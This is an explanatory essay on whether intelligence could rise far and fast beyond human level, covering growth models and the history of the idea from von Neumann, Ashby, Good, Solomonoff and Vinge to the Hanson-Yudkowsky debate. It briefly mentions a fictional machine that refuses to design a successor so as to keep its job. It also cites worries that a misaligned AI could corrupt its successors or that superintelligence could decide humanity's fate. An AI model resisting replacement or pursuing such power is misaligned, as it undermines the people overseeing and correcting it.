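# Could intelligence be amplified far and fast beyond the human level, and what would limit it?

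## What a large and rapid jump in intelligence would mean

Intelligence amplification is any process that raises the problem-solving ability of a person, a machine or a combination of the two. The term often refers only to tools that help people think, but in its wider sense it also includes drugs, gene editing, brain implants and building better AI systems.

Designing a mind is intellectual work, so a slightly better designer might produce something better than itself, which might then do the same. An intelligence explosion is a rapid rise in intelligence caused by such a loop, whether or not it later levels off. The loop is called recursive self-improvement when AI systems help build better AI systems, which help build the next ones, no matter how much of the work people still do. The possible end product is a superintelligence, a mind that far exceeds the best humans in nearly all intellectual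 work.

People often fail to distinguish whether intelligence can rise far above the human level, whether it can do so quickly, and what would stop it. Someone can consistently believe that it can rise that far but not quickly.

### Intelligence and its yardsticks

*A Collection of Definitions of Intelligence* (Legg and Hutter, 2007) compares dozens of definitions and adopts a working one, that intelligence measures "an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments". An agent is anything that acts, whether a person, an animal or a program. *On the universal definition of intelligence* (2026) ranks this definition among those closest to consensus and says it also works for non-humans. A companion paper, *Universal Intelligence* (2007), stresses that the wide range includes situations nobody can fully anticipate, so an agent that learns quickly counts as more intelligent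 than one with a large stock of ready answers.

*From AGI to ASI*, a Google DeepMind report (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), uses a formal version of the definition as a background measure. It averages an agent's performance across every task a computer could in principle pose, giving simpler tasks more weight. Nobody can run that test, but it shows that intelligence in this sense is a matter of degree, with no special point at the human level. It measures only what a system can do, so it leaves open whether the system is conscious.

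Intelligence has no agreed unit, so "twice as intelligent" has no settled meaning. *From Human-Level AI Tales to AI Leveling Human Scales* (2026) notes that temperature scales, by contrast, rest on reference points such as freezing and boiling water.

Writers have therefore used comparisons to say how far "far above human" is. The philosopher David Chalmers counts a system as superintelligent if it is at least as far beyond the most intelligent human as that human is beyond a mouse (Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, a paper that set out the argument for an intelligence explosion as premises). This comparison is hard to check. Genewein and colleagues propose a standard that is closer to a test. The system should reliably outperform tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts who spend ten years on a single problem, and should finish in a tenth of the time or less. The experts are limited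 to the technology of 2010 so that they can't build a superintelligence to solve the problem for them. Programs such as AlphaGo, which beat the best human players at one board game, meet neither standard because they do nothing else.

### How far and how fast

If some ability rose a hundredfold over a century, it would grow by under 5% a year, about the pace of a fast-growing economy. The same rise in a single year would be a different kind of event, even though the end point is identical.

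Chalmers distinguishes an intelligence explosion, in which each generation of machines is cleverer than the last, from a speed explosion, in which each generation runs faster. Either could happen without the other. Machines could think the same thoughts ever faster, or each new design could be much cleverer but take just as long to build. *What Improves, Who Drives It* (2026), a research roadmap on recursive self-improvement, makes the second point about current AI, noting that a larger gain in one generation does not necessarily make the next one arrive sooner. Some delays depend little on how good the new idea is. In *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion*, Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill (2025) estimate that training a new leading model takes about three months and building a chip factory takes years, though they expect AI to shorten such lags.

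A fast rise also does not require continued acceleration. If AI took over research from people and made it ten times faster, and the pace then held steady, each year would bring as much progress as a decade did before. Ord (2026) considers this case in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* and regards it as dangerous even without further acceleration.

The usual terms for the transition from human-level AI to superintelligence come from Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014). According to *Superintelligence 6*, a reading-group guide to the relevant chapter, a slow takeoff lasts decades or centuries, a moderate one months or years, and a fast one minutes to days.

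### Diminishing returns and ceilings

A ceiling is a level that an ability cannot pass, however much effort is made. Diminishing returns mean only that each further unit of effort yields less improvement than the one before. The table shows the difference in made-up units. Every row starts at 1, and every round takes the same effort.

| Growth | Rule | Start | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
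| Linear | add 1 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 |
| Exponential | double | 1 | 2 | 4 | 8 | 16 | 32 | 64 |
| Faster than exponential | multiply by 2, then 3, then 4 … | 1 | 2 | 6 | 24 | 120 | 720 | 5,040 |
| Levelling off | almost double, then slow down near a ceiling of 20 | 1 | 1.95 | 3.7 | 6.7 | 11.2 | 16.1 | 19.2 |
| Diminishing returns, no ceiling | add 1, then ½, then ⅓ … | 1 | 2 | 2.5 | 2.8 | 3.1 | 3.3 | 3.45 |

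The last row has no ceiling and will pass 20 after about 100 million rounds. The row above it gets most of the way to 20 in six rounds but never exceeds it. Over the next few rounds, steep diminishing returns can therefore limit progress more than a ceiling does, even though they don't prevent any level from being reached eventually.

If returns shrink fast enough, the total gain in intelligence is limited. In Chalmers's example, a 10% gain in intelligence yields only a 5% gain in the next generation, then 2.5%, and so on. Compounded, these gains approach a limit about 21% above the starting level.

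Early on, the exponential and levelling-off rows are hard to tell apart, at 4 and 3.7 in round two. If the ceiling were 20 million instead of 20, they would stay close for about twenty rounds. A good fit to an exponential curve so far is therefore weak evidence about where growth will end.

Economists and AI forecasters often put most of these patterns into one equation:

dA/dt = k·Aᵖ

Here A is the capability, dA/dt is the rate at which it grows, k is a constant, and the exponent p sets how strongly current capability contributes to the next gain. Growth is linear when p = 0 and exponential when p = 1. Between those values it is faster than linear but slower than exponential; with p = ½, for instance, capability grows with the square of time. When p is negative, growth is slower than linear but never stops, so diminishing returns alone cannot produce a ceiling in this model. Ord treats this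 as a by-product of the simple formula rather than a finding about the world. Subtracting a term that starts small and grows with A gives a ceiling at level K: dA/dt = kA − kA²/K. When A reaches K, the two terms cancel and growth ends. The levelling-off row uses a step-by-step version of that equation.

With p above 1, capability goes to infinity in a finite time. If p = 2, k = 1 and the starting value is 1, capability is 1/(1 − t), which reaches 2 at t = 0.5, 10 at t = 0.9 and 100 at t = 0.99, and goes to infinity at t = 1. Mathematicians call such a point a singularity, and futurists borrowed the word. Ord is not sure that anyone in the field expects a real quantity to become infinite. The usual view is that such a curve might fit for a while, possibly across a huge range of capability, until something outside the model changes how capability grows. Growth can also be faster than exponential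 without a singularity, as in the table's third row, where every entry is finite.

How fast intelligence grows also depends on how ability scales with effective compute, which is physical computing power multiplied by the efficiency of the algorithms that run on it. Genewein and colleagues estimate that effective compute grows about tenfold a year. Computing power per dollar rises 1.5 times, spending 2.5 times and algorithmic efficiency 3 times, which gives 11.25 before they round down. A decade at that rate would multiply effective compute by ten billion. If each equal step in ability needs ten times the effective compute of the step before, ability would rise by one step a year, which is linear growth, but if ability is proportional to effective compute, it would grow exponentially. Genewein and colleagues leave open whether one of these relationships holds or something in between. They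 add that recursive self-improvement could make growth faster than exponential before frictions bend it into an S-shape.

Several kinds of limit could stop an intelligence explosion. Ord begins with limits on intelligence itself, since even an ideal reasoner has to run experiments to learn some things and loses a game that is stacked against it. Silicon chips, neural networks, the available training data, or some weakness of the AI that started the process might impose much lower limits. An explosion could stall at any of these, so it is an extra assumption that it would continue to the limits of intelligence. Each round of improvement might also have a minimum duration, which would limit how fast intelligence grows but not how far.

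### Enhancing people or building machines

One route to greater intelligence is to enhance the human brain. Chalmers lists genes, drugs, surgery, education and implants among the means, along with the "extended mind", in which a brain and the many tools around it can together do far more than the brain alone. *Superintelligence 6* reports Bostrom's view that better diet and public health have steeply diminishing returns, while drugs may still offer some easy gains because they have had little attention. Genetic enhancement should get easier as the methods improve and harder again later. Each round would also take twenty-odd years, because the children have to grow up, so repeated rounds might raise intelligence a long way but could hardly do so quickly. Chalmers suspects that anything with a biological core will meet limits on processing speed and perhaps on brain architecture, and that this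 sort of enhancement is at best a first stage.

The other route is to build machines. Bostrom distinguishes three ways they could surpass people, which are being faster, more numerous or better at thinking. *Superintelligence 5*, a guide to a chapter of Bostrom's book, compares these to a baker baking a cake faster, baking more cakes or baking better ones. These improvements do not substitute freely for one another. In the guide's example, a person working at ten times normal speed would find a single fact on the internet in a tenth of the time, whereas ten people searching side by side would be only a little quicker than one. Better thinking is the hardest to picture because it means doing things humans cannot do in practice at all, just as humans do things other animals cannot.

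Machines have some advantages over humans that nobody disputes in principle. A human expert takes decades to train, but once an AI system has learned something, its operators can copy it, with its memories, as many times as their computers allow. The copies can pool what each learns. Operators can also pause the system, speed it up or move it to better hardware. Genewein and colleagues point out that these advantages grow with computing power, while the brain has no comparable way to expand.

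The two routes, building AI and enhancing people, overlap in practice. *AI as IA* (2025) examines AI as a means of enhancing people, and a scientist who works with a capable AI assistant is an example of both. This is one reason to fix the human baseline at the present level. Otherwise the level a machine has to exceed would keep rising as people's tools improved.

### Why the answer matters for catastrophic risk

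People need time to notice mistakes before they can correct them. If a developer takes six months to discover a serious flaw in its systems while research is running ten times faster than usual, the technology will meanwhile have advanced as far as it would in five years at the ordinary pace. Forethought's *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* describes the same difficulty for whole societies: an intelligence explosion would by default leave no time for extended deliberation or slow trial and error, and human institutions work on a longer timescale.

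Ord argues that acceleration would probably speed up the work that creates risk more than it would speed up safety research or public deliberation. Bigger jumps between releases would remove the chance to learn from harm done by moderately powerful systems. Small leads would also widen, since a three-month lead at ten times the pace is equal to two and a half years of ordinary progress. Ord also fears that a single AI whose goals conflicted with its makers' goals could corrupt every successor it helped build. That danger would exist at any speed, but slower progress would give people more chances to catch it.

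The limit on intelligence matters because intelligence brings power. Bostrom's short essay *Superintelligence* (2009) argues that humanity owes its dominant position to its brains, since human muscles and teeth are nothing special. His later book of the same title argues that, just as the fate of gorillas now depends more on humans than on gorillas, the fate of humans might come to depend on a machine superintelligence. The book adds that humans have an advantage over gorillas because they get to make the first move.

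The parallel is suggestive but incomplete, because intelligence does not convert into power at a fixed rate. Genewein and colleagues insist that a superintelligence would be neither all-knowing nor all-powerful. Chalmers considers it a substantive question whether greater intelligence brings other abilities, such as the capacity to do science or to take over the world, and thinks each ability has to be examined separately. He expects the potential benefits, including cures for all known diseases and an end to poverty, to be as large as the dangers, which include an end to the human race. A low ceiling on intelligence would limit both the benefits and the dangers.

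The worst prospect is a rapid rise in intelligence toward a limit far above the human level. If reaching that limit took two centuries, people would have generations to adjust. If the rise were sudden but stalled just above the best human researchers, it would be a shock, but existing institutions might survive it.

Whether any of this could happen depends on whether intelligent machines could repeatedly design more intelligent successors. The key assumption, which Chalmers calls the proportionality thesis, is that an increase in intelligence brings at least a proportionate increase in the capacity to design intelligent systems. The statistician I. J. Good set out the basic argument in 1965, and people have debated versions of it since, though for most of that time no machine could help design its successor.

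## The first arguments, from von Neumann to Vinge (1948–1993)

Everyday experience suggests that a maker must be more complex than the thing it makes. If that were true of minds, no designer could produce a mind better than its own, and a loop of improvement could never start. The mathematician John von Neumann worked on this problem in lectures in 1948 and 1949. After his death, Arthur Burks published the 1949 lectures in *Theory of Self-Reproducing Automata*.

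### Von Neumann's complexity threshold

An automaton is a machine that runs by itself according to fixed rules. Von Neumann noticed that people find two opposite statements about automata obvious. One is that an automaton can only build something simpler than itself, because, like a factory, it must contain a full description of the product plus rules for assembling it. Complexity should then fall with each generation. The other is that complexity can rise, because living things have distant ancestors that were vastly simpler. Von Neumann used "complexity" to mean the difficulty and intricacy of what an object can do, though he thought his conclusion would also hold for a count of parts.

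To settle the matter he designed a machine on paper. It floats among an unlimited supply of about a dozen kinds of simple part, such as rigid bars, switches, "muscles" that contract, and tools that join or cut. It has three units:

- A constructor (A) reads a coded description of any machine and builds that machine, using up the description as it goes.
- A copier (B) turns one description into two.
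- A controller (C) runs the copier, then the constructor, then ties the new machine to the spare description and cuts both loose.

None of these units answers the objection alone. The constructor needs a description as complex as its product, and the copier only duplicates what it receives. But the whole machine can reproduce if it carries a description of A, B and C. The copier makes a second copy of the description, the constructor uses one copy to build a new A, B and C, and the controller attaches the other copy to the new machine. The offspring is a full replica, so it can reproduce in the same way. Because the copier duplicates the description without interpreting it, the description does not have to contain a description of itself, which would have to contain another, and so on forever.

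If the description also covers an extra device D, the offspring has all its maker's working parts, plus D. A random change to the description of D passes to all later generations, like an inherited mutation, but a change to the description of A, B or C usually leaves the offspring unable to reproduce.

Von Neumann concluded that automata below a critical size can build only automata simpler than themselves. Above that size, the process "if properly arranged, can become explosive", with each automaton producing others that are more complex and more capable. He guessed that the critical size was in the millions of parts, but said he had no good estimate.

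This fully answers the claim that no machine can match or exceed its maker, but it doesn't show that machines will improve. The plan for D was already in the description, either because someone wrote it or because it arose by a lucky mutation. Von Neumann later listed as a separate question whether automata could progress to more complicated and more efficient types, and wrote that an answer would need a clearer definition of efficiency. In nature, the improvements came from blind trial and error over billions of years. A designer that understood what it was changing might need far fewer trials, but von Neumann didn't try to show that in the lectures.

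### Ashby's intelligence amplifier

The British psychiatrist W. Ross Ashby took on a similar objection about problem-solving, that a device can select only what its designer made it select and so can do no more than the designer. Ashby (1956), in *Design for an Intelligence Amplifier*, started from the tested range of human IQ, which thins out above 150 and is empty above 200. He compared looking for a genius to breeding stronger slaves in ancient Rome. What actually increased people's physical power was the engine. A modern workman had a thousand horsepower available and could supply about a tenth of one with his own muscles, and an amplifier of the same ratio would give a thinker an IQ of a million. (The figure is rhetorical, since IQ scores rank people against one another and have no meaning at that level.)

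Amplifying intelligence requires a definition of it, and Ashby defined it as appropriate selection. Producing candidate answers is easy. Ashby calculated that molecular collisions in a cubic centimetre of air, read in a suitable code, produce a short trigonometric equation of about 73 binary digits more than a hundred thousand times a second. They also produce every false equation of the same length. Children who learn mathematics write fewer equations because they become more selective and stop writing false ones.

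Selection can happen in two stages, and the second can be much larger than the first. In Ashby's example, a man who needs a plumber has to choose between the only two he knows, Brown and Green. Choosing Green is a selection of one bit, or one yes-or-no choice. His secretary then finds Green's number among the 50,000 in the directory, which is a selection of 15.6 bits, since 2^15.6 is about 50,000. Similarly, a stoker uses a little energy shoveling coal to release a great deal more.

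A problem-solving machine on this plan needs a source of random variation and a test, and it keeps changing until it passes the test. Ashby had built a small one, the homeostat, which searched about 300,000 random settings for one that held four needles steady at the centre. He had provided the settings but had not worked out which would succeed.

The weak point is the time a search can take. At a million combinations a second, checking every combination to find the best next two moves in a simplified chess position would take nearly a billion billion years. Ashby replied that this is an upper bound. If a problem has a thousand components with a hundred possibilities each, trying every combination is hopeless, but if each component can be tested separately, the search needs only 100,000 trials, or a little over a day at one per second. Models, past knowledge and smooth relationships between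 cause and effect shorten a search further. Ashby left it to case-by-case study to determine how far real problems break up like this, and claimed only that the possibility was "still open".

Ashby's analogy with the engine holds where he needed it to, because a designer can recognise a solution without being able to find it. Just as the engine's extra energy comes from coal, the amplifier's extra selection has to come from a vast number of trials or from knowledge already collected, such as the telephone directory. Ashby's amplifier doesn't build a better amplifier, so its gain in intelligence doesn't feed back into further gains.

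J. C. R. Licklider, in 1960, and Douglas Engelbart, in 1962, had the nearer aim of making people more capable by having them work closely with computers. I. J. Good expected such partnerships to produce the best intellectual work until a machine surpassed people altogether.

### Good's argument, step by step

Good had worked with Alan Turing on wartime codebreaking. Muehlhauser (2012), in *AI Risk & Opportunity*, a timeline of early ideas, quotes Turing's prediction in 1951 that thinking machines would soon "outstrip our feeble powers", and dates Good's first description of the mechanism to 1959. The well-known version is in Good's *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, published in 1965. It takes only a few sentences, in a long paper that is mostly about memory and meaning in the brain. With the missing steps written in, it runs as follows:

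1. An ultraintelligent machine is one that can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any human, however clever.
2. People can build such a machine.
3. Designing machines is an intellectual activity.
4. So an ultraintelligent machine can design better machines than any human can.
5. *Unstated:* it can design a machine better than itself.
6. *Unstated:* its successors can do the same, and the gains do not shrink away.
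7. So there will be an "intelligence explosion", which leaves human intelligence far behind.

The first unstated step is that if the ultraintelligent machine is the best thing people can design, a better designer should be able to design something better. This doesn't necessarily follow. Good's definition compares the machine with any one person, but a large community would build it over decades, so the machine could be better than each engineer alive and still be a weaker designer than the whole profession that produced it. A better designer might also reach the same designs sooner or more cheaply without going beyond them.

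Good's argument depends more on the second unstated step, repetition, which Ord notes is only implicit in Good's text. Von Neumann's threshold makes repetition possible, but how far it leads depends on the size of the gains. If each gain is half the one before, as in Chalmers's example, the series levels off near where it began. Good wrote that the explosion would "unquestionably" follow, but gave no reason why the gains should stay large enough.

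Three years earlier, in *The Social Implications of Artificial Intelligence*, Good (1962) had considered that machines might reach a ceiling, becoming very useful only for retrieving information, translating, and writing uninspired music and poetry. In that case, he thought, the main hope of explosive progress would be men and women specially bred for genius, who might then break through the machines' ceiling. He called it "odds on" that no such ceiling exists, but gave no argument for this. An editor's note in the same volume added that some scientific problems might hold up even a very good artificial mind for a long time.

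Good based his claim that people could build the machine on a guess about cost. B. V. Bowden had said on British television that there was no point in building a machine with a man's intelligence, since it is easier to make human brains in the usual way. Good agreed that an artificial mind of ordinary intelligence would be a waste of money, but he thought it "fairly probable" that anyone able to build one could reach ultraintelligence at double the cost. The 1962 essay similarly argues that the hard part is to match the latent intelligence of a small lizard. A machine with the latent intelligence of a human baby would then cost many times more, and one that matched a baby Newton only a small percentage more than that. People would educate this machine, teach it how it was made, and ask it to design a larger and more economical one.

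Good also discussed whether the machine would cooperate. He mentioned a science fiction story in which a machine refuses to design a better one because it doesn't want to lose its job, and replied that it could still improve itself gradually by adding new equipment. His best-known remark is that the first ultraintelligent machine is the last invention people need ever make, provided that the machine is "docile enough" to tell them how to keep it under control.

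The seven steps include no timescale, so the argument that each machine can design a better one could hold even if a century passed between machines. But Good plainly meant a claim about speed. In a note to the 1962 essay, he defined "explosive" as far faster than any science had ever developed, and he expected medicine to make giant strides every month.

### The speed argument

Ray Solomonoff, a founder of the mathematical theory of machine learning, supplied a reason for the process to be fast. The argument is easiest to see in a simplified form that Eliezer Yudkowsky posted to the Extropians mailing list in November 1996. Suppose that computing speed doubles for every two years of work by the people who design computers. Now replace those people with equally able minds that run on the computers. The first doubling takes two years. The researchers then think twice as fast, so their next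 two years of work take one calendar year, the two years after that take six months, and so on:

2 + 1 + ½ + ¼ + … = 4 years

Each term covers half the time remaining before the four-year mark, so the total approaches 4 but never passes it. At the end of each doubling, the speed is 4/(4 − *t*), where *t* is the number of years elapsed. This is the kind of curve that the growth equation gives with p = 2, and it goes to infinity at four years. If the researchers sped up continuously instead of in jumps at the end of each doubling, their speed would go to infinity in just under three years.

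The later terms show how much the sum takes for granted. After twenty doublings the researchers run about a million times faster than at the start, and the twenty-first doubling takes one minute. They have two years in which to think, by their own clock, but in that minute somebody also has to manufacture the new chips, install them and move the researchers across. The sum therefore assumes:

- that software minds as good as human researchers already exist;
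- that thinking is the only thing that takes time, or that experiments and factories speed up just as much;
- that each doubling needs no more thought than the last;
- that no physical limit on computing speed is near.

Yudkowsky's argument doesn't assume that anyone gets cleverer. He offered it as a reply to the economist Robin Hanson, who had pointed out that getting smarter might become harder so quickly that smarter beings would take longer over each step. Yudkowsky argued that faster hardware would outrun any such difficulty. Hanson (1996) replied that computer power is not smartness, and that the step from calendar years to the researchers' own years needed a more detailed argument. Another subscriber argued that speed alone would be enough once machines match people, but noted that the designers of the day were human, so faster computers did not make them think any faster. Past doublings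 are therefore weak evidence of what happens when the designers run on the computers they design. Faster thinking also can't make up for a difficulty that grows quickly enough. If each doubling of speed took three times as much thought as the one before, the calendar time per doubling would rise by half at every step.

Solomonoff (1985), in *The time scale of artificial intelligence*, had a fuller model, with more researchers in place of faster ones. It starts from the price of computing, which he took to halve every four years. Once artificial computer scientists double the size of the profession, the price should halve in two. Let *c* be the size of the profession, human and artificial, with 1 as its size at the start. Let *x* be the computing power that a dollar buys, also 1 at the start, and *s* the rate of spending on artificial researchers. Then

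dc/dt = s·x

d(ln x)/dt = g·c

The first line means that the profession grows by whatever the money buys. In the second, the percentage rate at which computing gets cheaper is proportional to the size of the profession, with *g* set at 0.173 so that a constant profession of size 1 gives a halving of price every four years. Combining the two gives

dc/dt = s + g(c² − 1)/2

Because of the *c*² term, doubling the profession when *c* is large quadruples its growth, and *c* reaches infinity at a definite date. If a year's spending at the starting price buys as many artificial researchers as there are human ones (*s* = 1), that takes about four and a half years. With a tenth of the money it takes about 11 years, and with a hundredth a little over 21. Cutting spending a hundredfold makes the wait less than five times as long, because most of the growth comes from cheaper computing.

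Solomonoff estimated dates for this, starting from a guess that hardware with the power of one human brain cost $10 million in 1985. He expected falling prices to cut that to $10,000 over forty years, so in about 2025, $100 million would buy the power of ten thousand brains, roughly as many as in the computer science profession. If $10 million were spent each year from then on, his equations would reach infinity about 11 years later, around 2036. He did not believe this would happen and took the infinity as a sign that the equations break down. But he thought the scientific community would very likely become a hundred times larger within those 11 years, and he compared the effect to a century of inventions, from relativity and aeroplanes to lasers and computers, arriving in a single year.

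The calculation depends on programs as well as hardware. Solomonoff thought the bottleneck was a general theory of problem-solving, which might take anywhere from 1 to 50 years. He also admitted that continued price falls depended on undiscovered technologies, for which "we only have a faith" based on past performance. In an afterthought he suggested that a machine with *n* times the computing power would be much more than *n* times as productive, because its parts could share ideas better than human colleagues can. Many later economic models assume the opposite, that extra researchers partly duplicate one another's work. Ord adds that growth cannot reach infinity unless the time for each round shrinks towards zero.

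### Vinge's routes and the predicted dates

Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science fiction writer, brought the idea to a wider public. His bibliography lists a 1983 piece in the magazine *Omni* as his first in print on the subject. The influential statement was his talk at a NASA symposium, *The Coming Technological Singularity* (Vinge, 1993). Vinge used "singularity" to mean a point beyond which existing ways of predicting the future fail, which is looser than the mathematical sense of a quantity going to infinity.

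Good and Solomonoff had mostly considered machines, but Vinge listed four ways in which greater-than-human intelligence might arise. Researchers might build a superhumanly intelligent computer, or a large network might become superhumanly intelligent together with its users. Links between humans and computers might also become so close that one could reasonably call the users superhumanly intelligent, or biologists might find ways to improve the natural human intellect. The first three depend heavily on better hardware, and the steady improvement of hardware was Vinge's main reason for expecting success within thirty years. But he thought software might cause a delay, because writing it would probably involve many false starts. He therefore expected self-aware machines only after hardware had become substantially more powerful than the brain.

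Any of the four could start the same process, because greater intelligence would drive faster progress, including the creation of still greater intelligence "on a still shorter time scale". Vinge drew an analogy with evolution, in which natural selection tests an invention by letting animals live or die, while people can try things out in their heads thousands of times faster. In *15 Selected posts from the Vinge singularity discussion*, a participant in an online debate objected that human progress had sped up enormously over a hundred thousand years with no change in the speed of the brain. Much of that acceleration must therefore have come from something else, which weakens any simple link between processor speed and progress, though faster minds could still make a difference.

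Good guessed in 1962 that his machine would arrive in 1978, and in 1965 he thought it more likely than not before the end of the century. Neither prediction came true. He had also expected large computers to reach a billion pulses per second by 1980, a speed that ordinary processors reached only around 2000. He was closer on the design. He expected a very large artificial neural network that learned by reinforcement and handled language well, although he imagined tiny radio sets connecting its neurons. The missed dates suggest that he underestimated how hard the machine would be to build, but they don't test his predictions about what would happen after it was built.

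Vinge said he would be surprised if greater-than-human intelligence came before 2005 or after 2030, and he still thought the range reasonable when he annotated the essay in 2003. At the end of 2026, four years of that range remain. AI systems now do part of the work of AI research, but no machine yet meets Good's definition, which requires it to far surpass people in every intellectual activity.

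## Apes, humans and geniuses: do small differences in brains have large effects? (2008–2013)

Good's argument works only if each gain in intelligence is large enough to produce the next, and he gave no evidence that it would be. Human evolution offers some evidence. Over a few million years, a short time in evolution, one line of apes became far better at thinking than its relatives, though its brain grew larger without changing its basic layout. If a modest change to an ape's brain eventually led to spacecraft, a modest change to a human-level mind might have effects just as large.

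Eliezer Yudkowsky pressed this argument on Robin Hanson in late 2008, on the blog they then shared. *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013) reprints the exchange with a transcript of their live debate in 2011. ("Foom" is slang for an AI's sudden leap in ability through self-improvement.) By 2008, Yudkowsky expected better ways of thinking to matter more than the faster chips of his 1996 argument. Both thought machine intelligence was more likely than not to arrive within a century. They disagreed about the chance that a single hand-written AI would go, without warning, from nearly powerless to overwhelmingly powerful. Hanson put it below 1% and Yudkowsky above 10%.

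### Chimpanzees and people

The table gives rounded figures for the two species.

| | Chimpanzee | Human |
|---|---|---|
| Brain volume | about 400 cm³ | about 1,350 cm³ |
| Neurons in the cerebral cortex | 6–7 billion | about 16 billion |
| Living population | a few hundred thousand | over 8 billion |
| Technology | sticks for fishing out ants, stones for cracking nuts | cities, vaccines, spacecraft |

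The ancestors of humans and chimpanzees separated roughly six million years ago. Where the two genomes line up, a little over 1% of the DNA letters differ, and counting inserted and deleted stretches raises the difference to about 4%. Yudkowsky's rough figures were five million years and 5%. These percentages don't measure how different the brains are, because one changed letter may do nothing or alter the growth of a whole organ.

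Yudkowsky pointed out that human and chimpanzee brains have almost exactly the same areas, some of them larger in humans, and that a few hundred thousand generations are too few to evolve much complex new machinery. He called human intelligence "the last layer of icing on the cake". Chimpanzees have skills that people lack, but they don't outperform people in any branch of science.

One of Yudkowsky's 2008 posts is a dialogue between two observers who have watched the universe up to the appearance of humans and have never seen intelligence before. The sceptic reasons that chimpanzees share 95% of their genome with humans, so they should be 95% as good at trading ideas. This wrongly assumes that similarity in results is proportional to similarity in design. In the live debate, Yudkowsky compared it to expecting that dialling 90% of a phone number's digits correctly will get the caller 90%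 of the way to reaching the person.

He explained the gap as a cascade, in which one improvement made the next more valuable, so the result could look like a jump without natural selection speeding up. Apes that could model one another's minds might have become better at modelling their own, which might have helped language develop. Language made politics possible, which in turn favoured cleverness. He offered this sequence as a guess, since the order can't be determined from fossils.

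### What evolution's record says about returns

In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, Yudkowsky (2013) turned the argument into a question about returns on investment, asking how much more intelligence a mind gains when it uses its intelligence to improve itself.

He illustrated this with the first nuclear reactor, which Enrico Fermi's team started in Chicago in 1942. When a uranium atom splits, it releases neutrons that may split other atoms. In Fermi's reactor, each fission caused an average of 1.0006 more, and the number of neutrons doubled every two minutes. At 0.9994, the chain reaction would have died out, though the reactor would have looked nearly identical and could have differed by only a layer of bricks.

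Self-improvement might similarly fizzle out, grow at a steady rate like the world economy, or explode. It might fizzle because many computing problems need exponentially more work for each equal step in performance. Suppose an AI's improvement is the base-10 logarithm of the work it invests. A million units of work then yield 6 units of improvement. If the AI adds those 6 units to its next million, the yield rises only to about 6.000003, so reinvestment achieves almost nothing.

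Yudkowsky argued that human evolution doesn't fit this pattern. If each step had been ten times harder than the last, the step from *Homo erectus* to modern humans should have taken ten times as long as the step from the ape-like *Australopithecus* to *Homo erectus*. It took about as long, or a little less. The brain also grew only about fourfold, so better thinking didn't require a hundredfold increase in hardware.

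Yudkowsky thought most of the improvement came from better wiring rather than from that growth in size, since selection can enlarge an organ quickly and a bigger ape brain would otherwise have sufficed long before. But the growth does show that extra brain tissue helped our ancestors survive and reproduce. The brain uses about 20% of the body's energy. Suppose a mutation let it do the same work on 19%. If extra thinking had brought little benefit, selection should have kept the energy saving and shrunk the brain. Instead brains grew and used more energy, much as cheaper lighting can lead people to spend more on light. Yudkowsky said there was almost no numerical evidence of how much intelligence the extra tissue added.

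He also used a standard result from population genetics to put a floor under the value of each improvement. If a mutation gives its bearers a small reproductive advantage *s* in a population of *N*, then

chance of spreading to everyone ≈ 2*s*

generations needed ≈ 2 ln(*N*)/*s*

In a population of half a million, a mutation that gives a 3% reproductive advantage has a 6% chance of spreading through the population, and takes about 875 generations to do so. With an advantage of 0.03%, the chance falls to 0.06% and the time rises to 87,500 generations. If improvements to the brain had come to give so small an advantage, they would mostly have stopped evolving.

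The weakest part of this argument is its use of evolutionary time to measure difficulty. Selection on brains may have intensified over time, because the more hominids did with their brains, the more their success depended on them. Later steps could then have been harder than earlier ones without taking longer. Yudkowsky accepted that selection had probably intensified, but replied that each mutation still had to provide some minimum benefit. That benefit is measured in offspring, though, and a small mental edge can bring many offspring if mates all prefer the wittiest. He conceded this too, and noted that an AI working on a scientific problem gets no such bonus for being slightly cleverer. This leaves a fairly strong case against a steep rise in difficulty on the way to humans, and a much weaker case for any particular rate of return.

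### Culture as the rival explanation

Hanson agreed that humans had gained a large advantage over other apes, but he doubted that it came from a superior brain design. "The key human advantage was accumulating insights via culture," Hanson wrote in 2011. People can add to what others have found, whereas an ape's discoveries mostly die with it. Culture brings only minor benefits until a group has enough of it, so the first species past that point could pull far ahead with a brain not much better than its neighbours'. Latecomers to farming and industry later caught up by copying, but chimpanzees could not catch up with humans that way.

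He counted three times when human capacities began to grow vastly faster: the arrival of humans, of farming and of industry. He thought each speedup came mainly from better ways to spread innovations, and that the last two needed no new kind of brain. He compared a mind to New York, which is powerful because of everything that has accumulated in it. A better street plan in an empty desert would attract few people, and an AI that started with a brilliant design but no knowledge would likewise be far behind the rest of the world.

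Hanson also used Douglas Engelbart's team as a test case. In the 1960s, the team set out to build computer tools that would help it build better tools. It demonstrated the mouse, hypertext and video conferencing in 1968, decades before most people used them. But the team did not go on to outpace everyone else, and in the early 1970s it lost most of its funding and dispersed. Hanson concluded that useful tools need thousands of small insights from a large community as well as a few big insights. Yudkowsky thought the team's feedback loop had been too weak to count as a test, because a mouse does not improve the brain of the person using it.

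Experiments with apes and children support much of Hanson's account. In a study published in 2007, Esther Herrmann, Michael Tomasello and colleagues gave the same tests to 106 chimpanzees, 32 orangutans and 105 children aged two and a half. The children and chimpanzees did about equally well on tasks about space, quantity and cause. On social tasks, such as copying a solution or following a pointing hand, the children succeeded about three-quarters of the time and the apes about a third. This difference appeared before the children had absorbed much of their culture. However, the testers were human, which may have helped the children more than the apes.

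In a second experiment, Lewis Dean, Kevin Laland and colleagues (2012) tested accumulation itself, using a puzzle box with three stages. Each stage gave a better reward than the last and required solving the one before. After 30 hours, one of 33 chimpanzees had reached the third stage. In five of eight groups of nursery-school children, at least two children reached it within two and a half hours. The successful children had taught, imitated and shared, and the chimpanzees had done very little of this.

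Chimpanzees outperform people at some tasks. *Henrich's The Secret of Our Success* (Collins, 2016), a review of a book by the anthropologist Joseph Henrich, describes trained chimpanzees that often recall the order of briefly flashed digits better than people do. Chimpanzees can also settle on the best strategy in a simple guessing game faster. Collins doubts how far this shows equal brain power, and it is unfair to compare chimpanzees that have practised a task with people who haven't.

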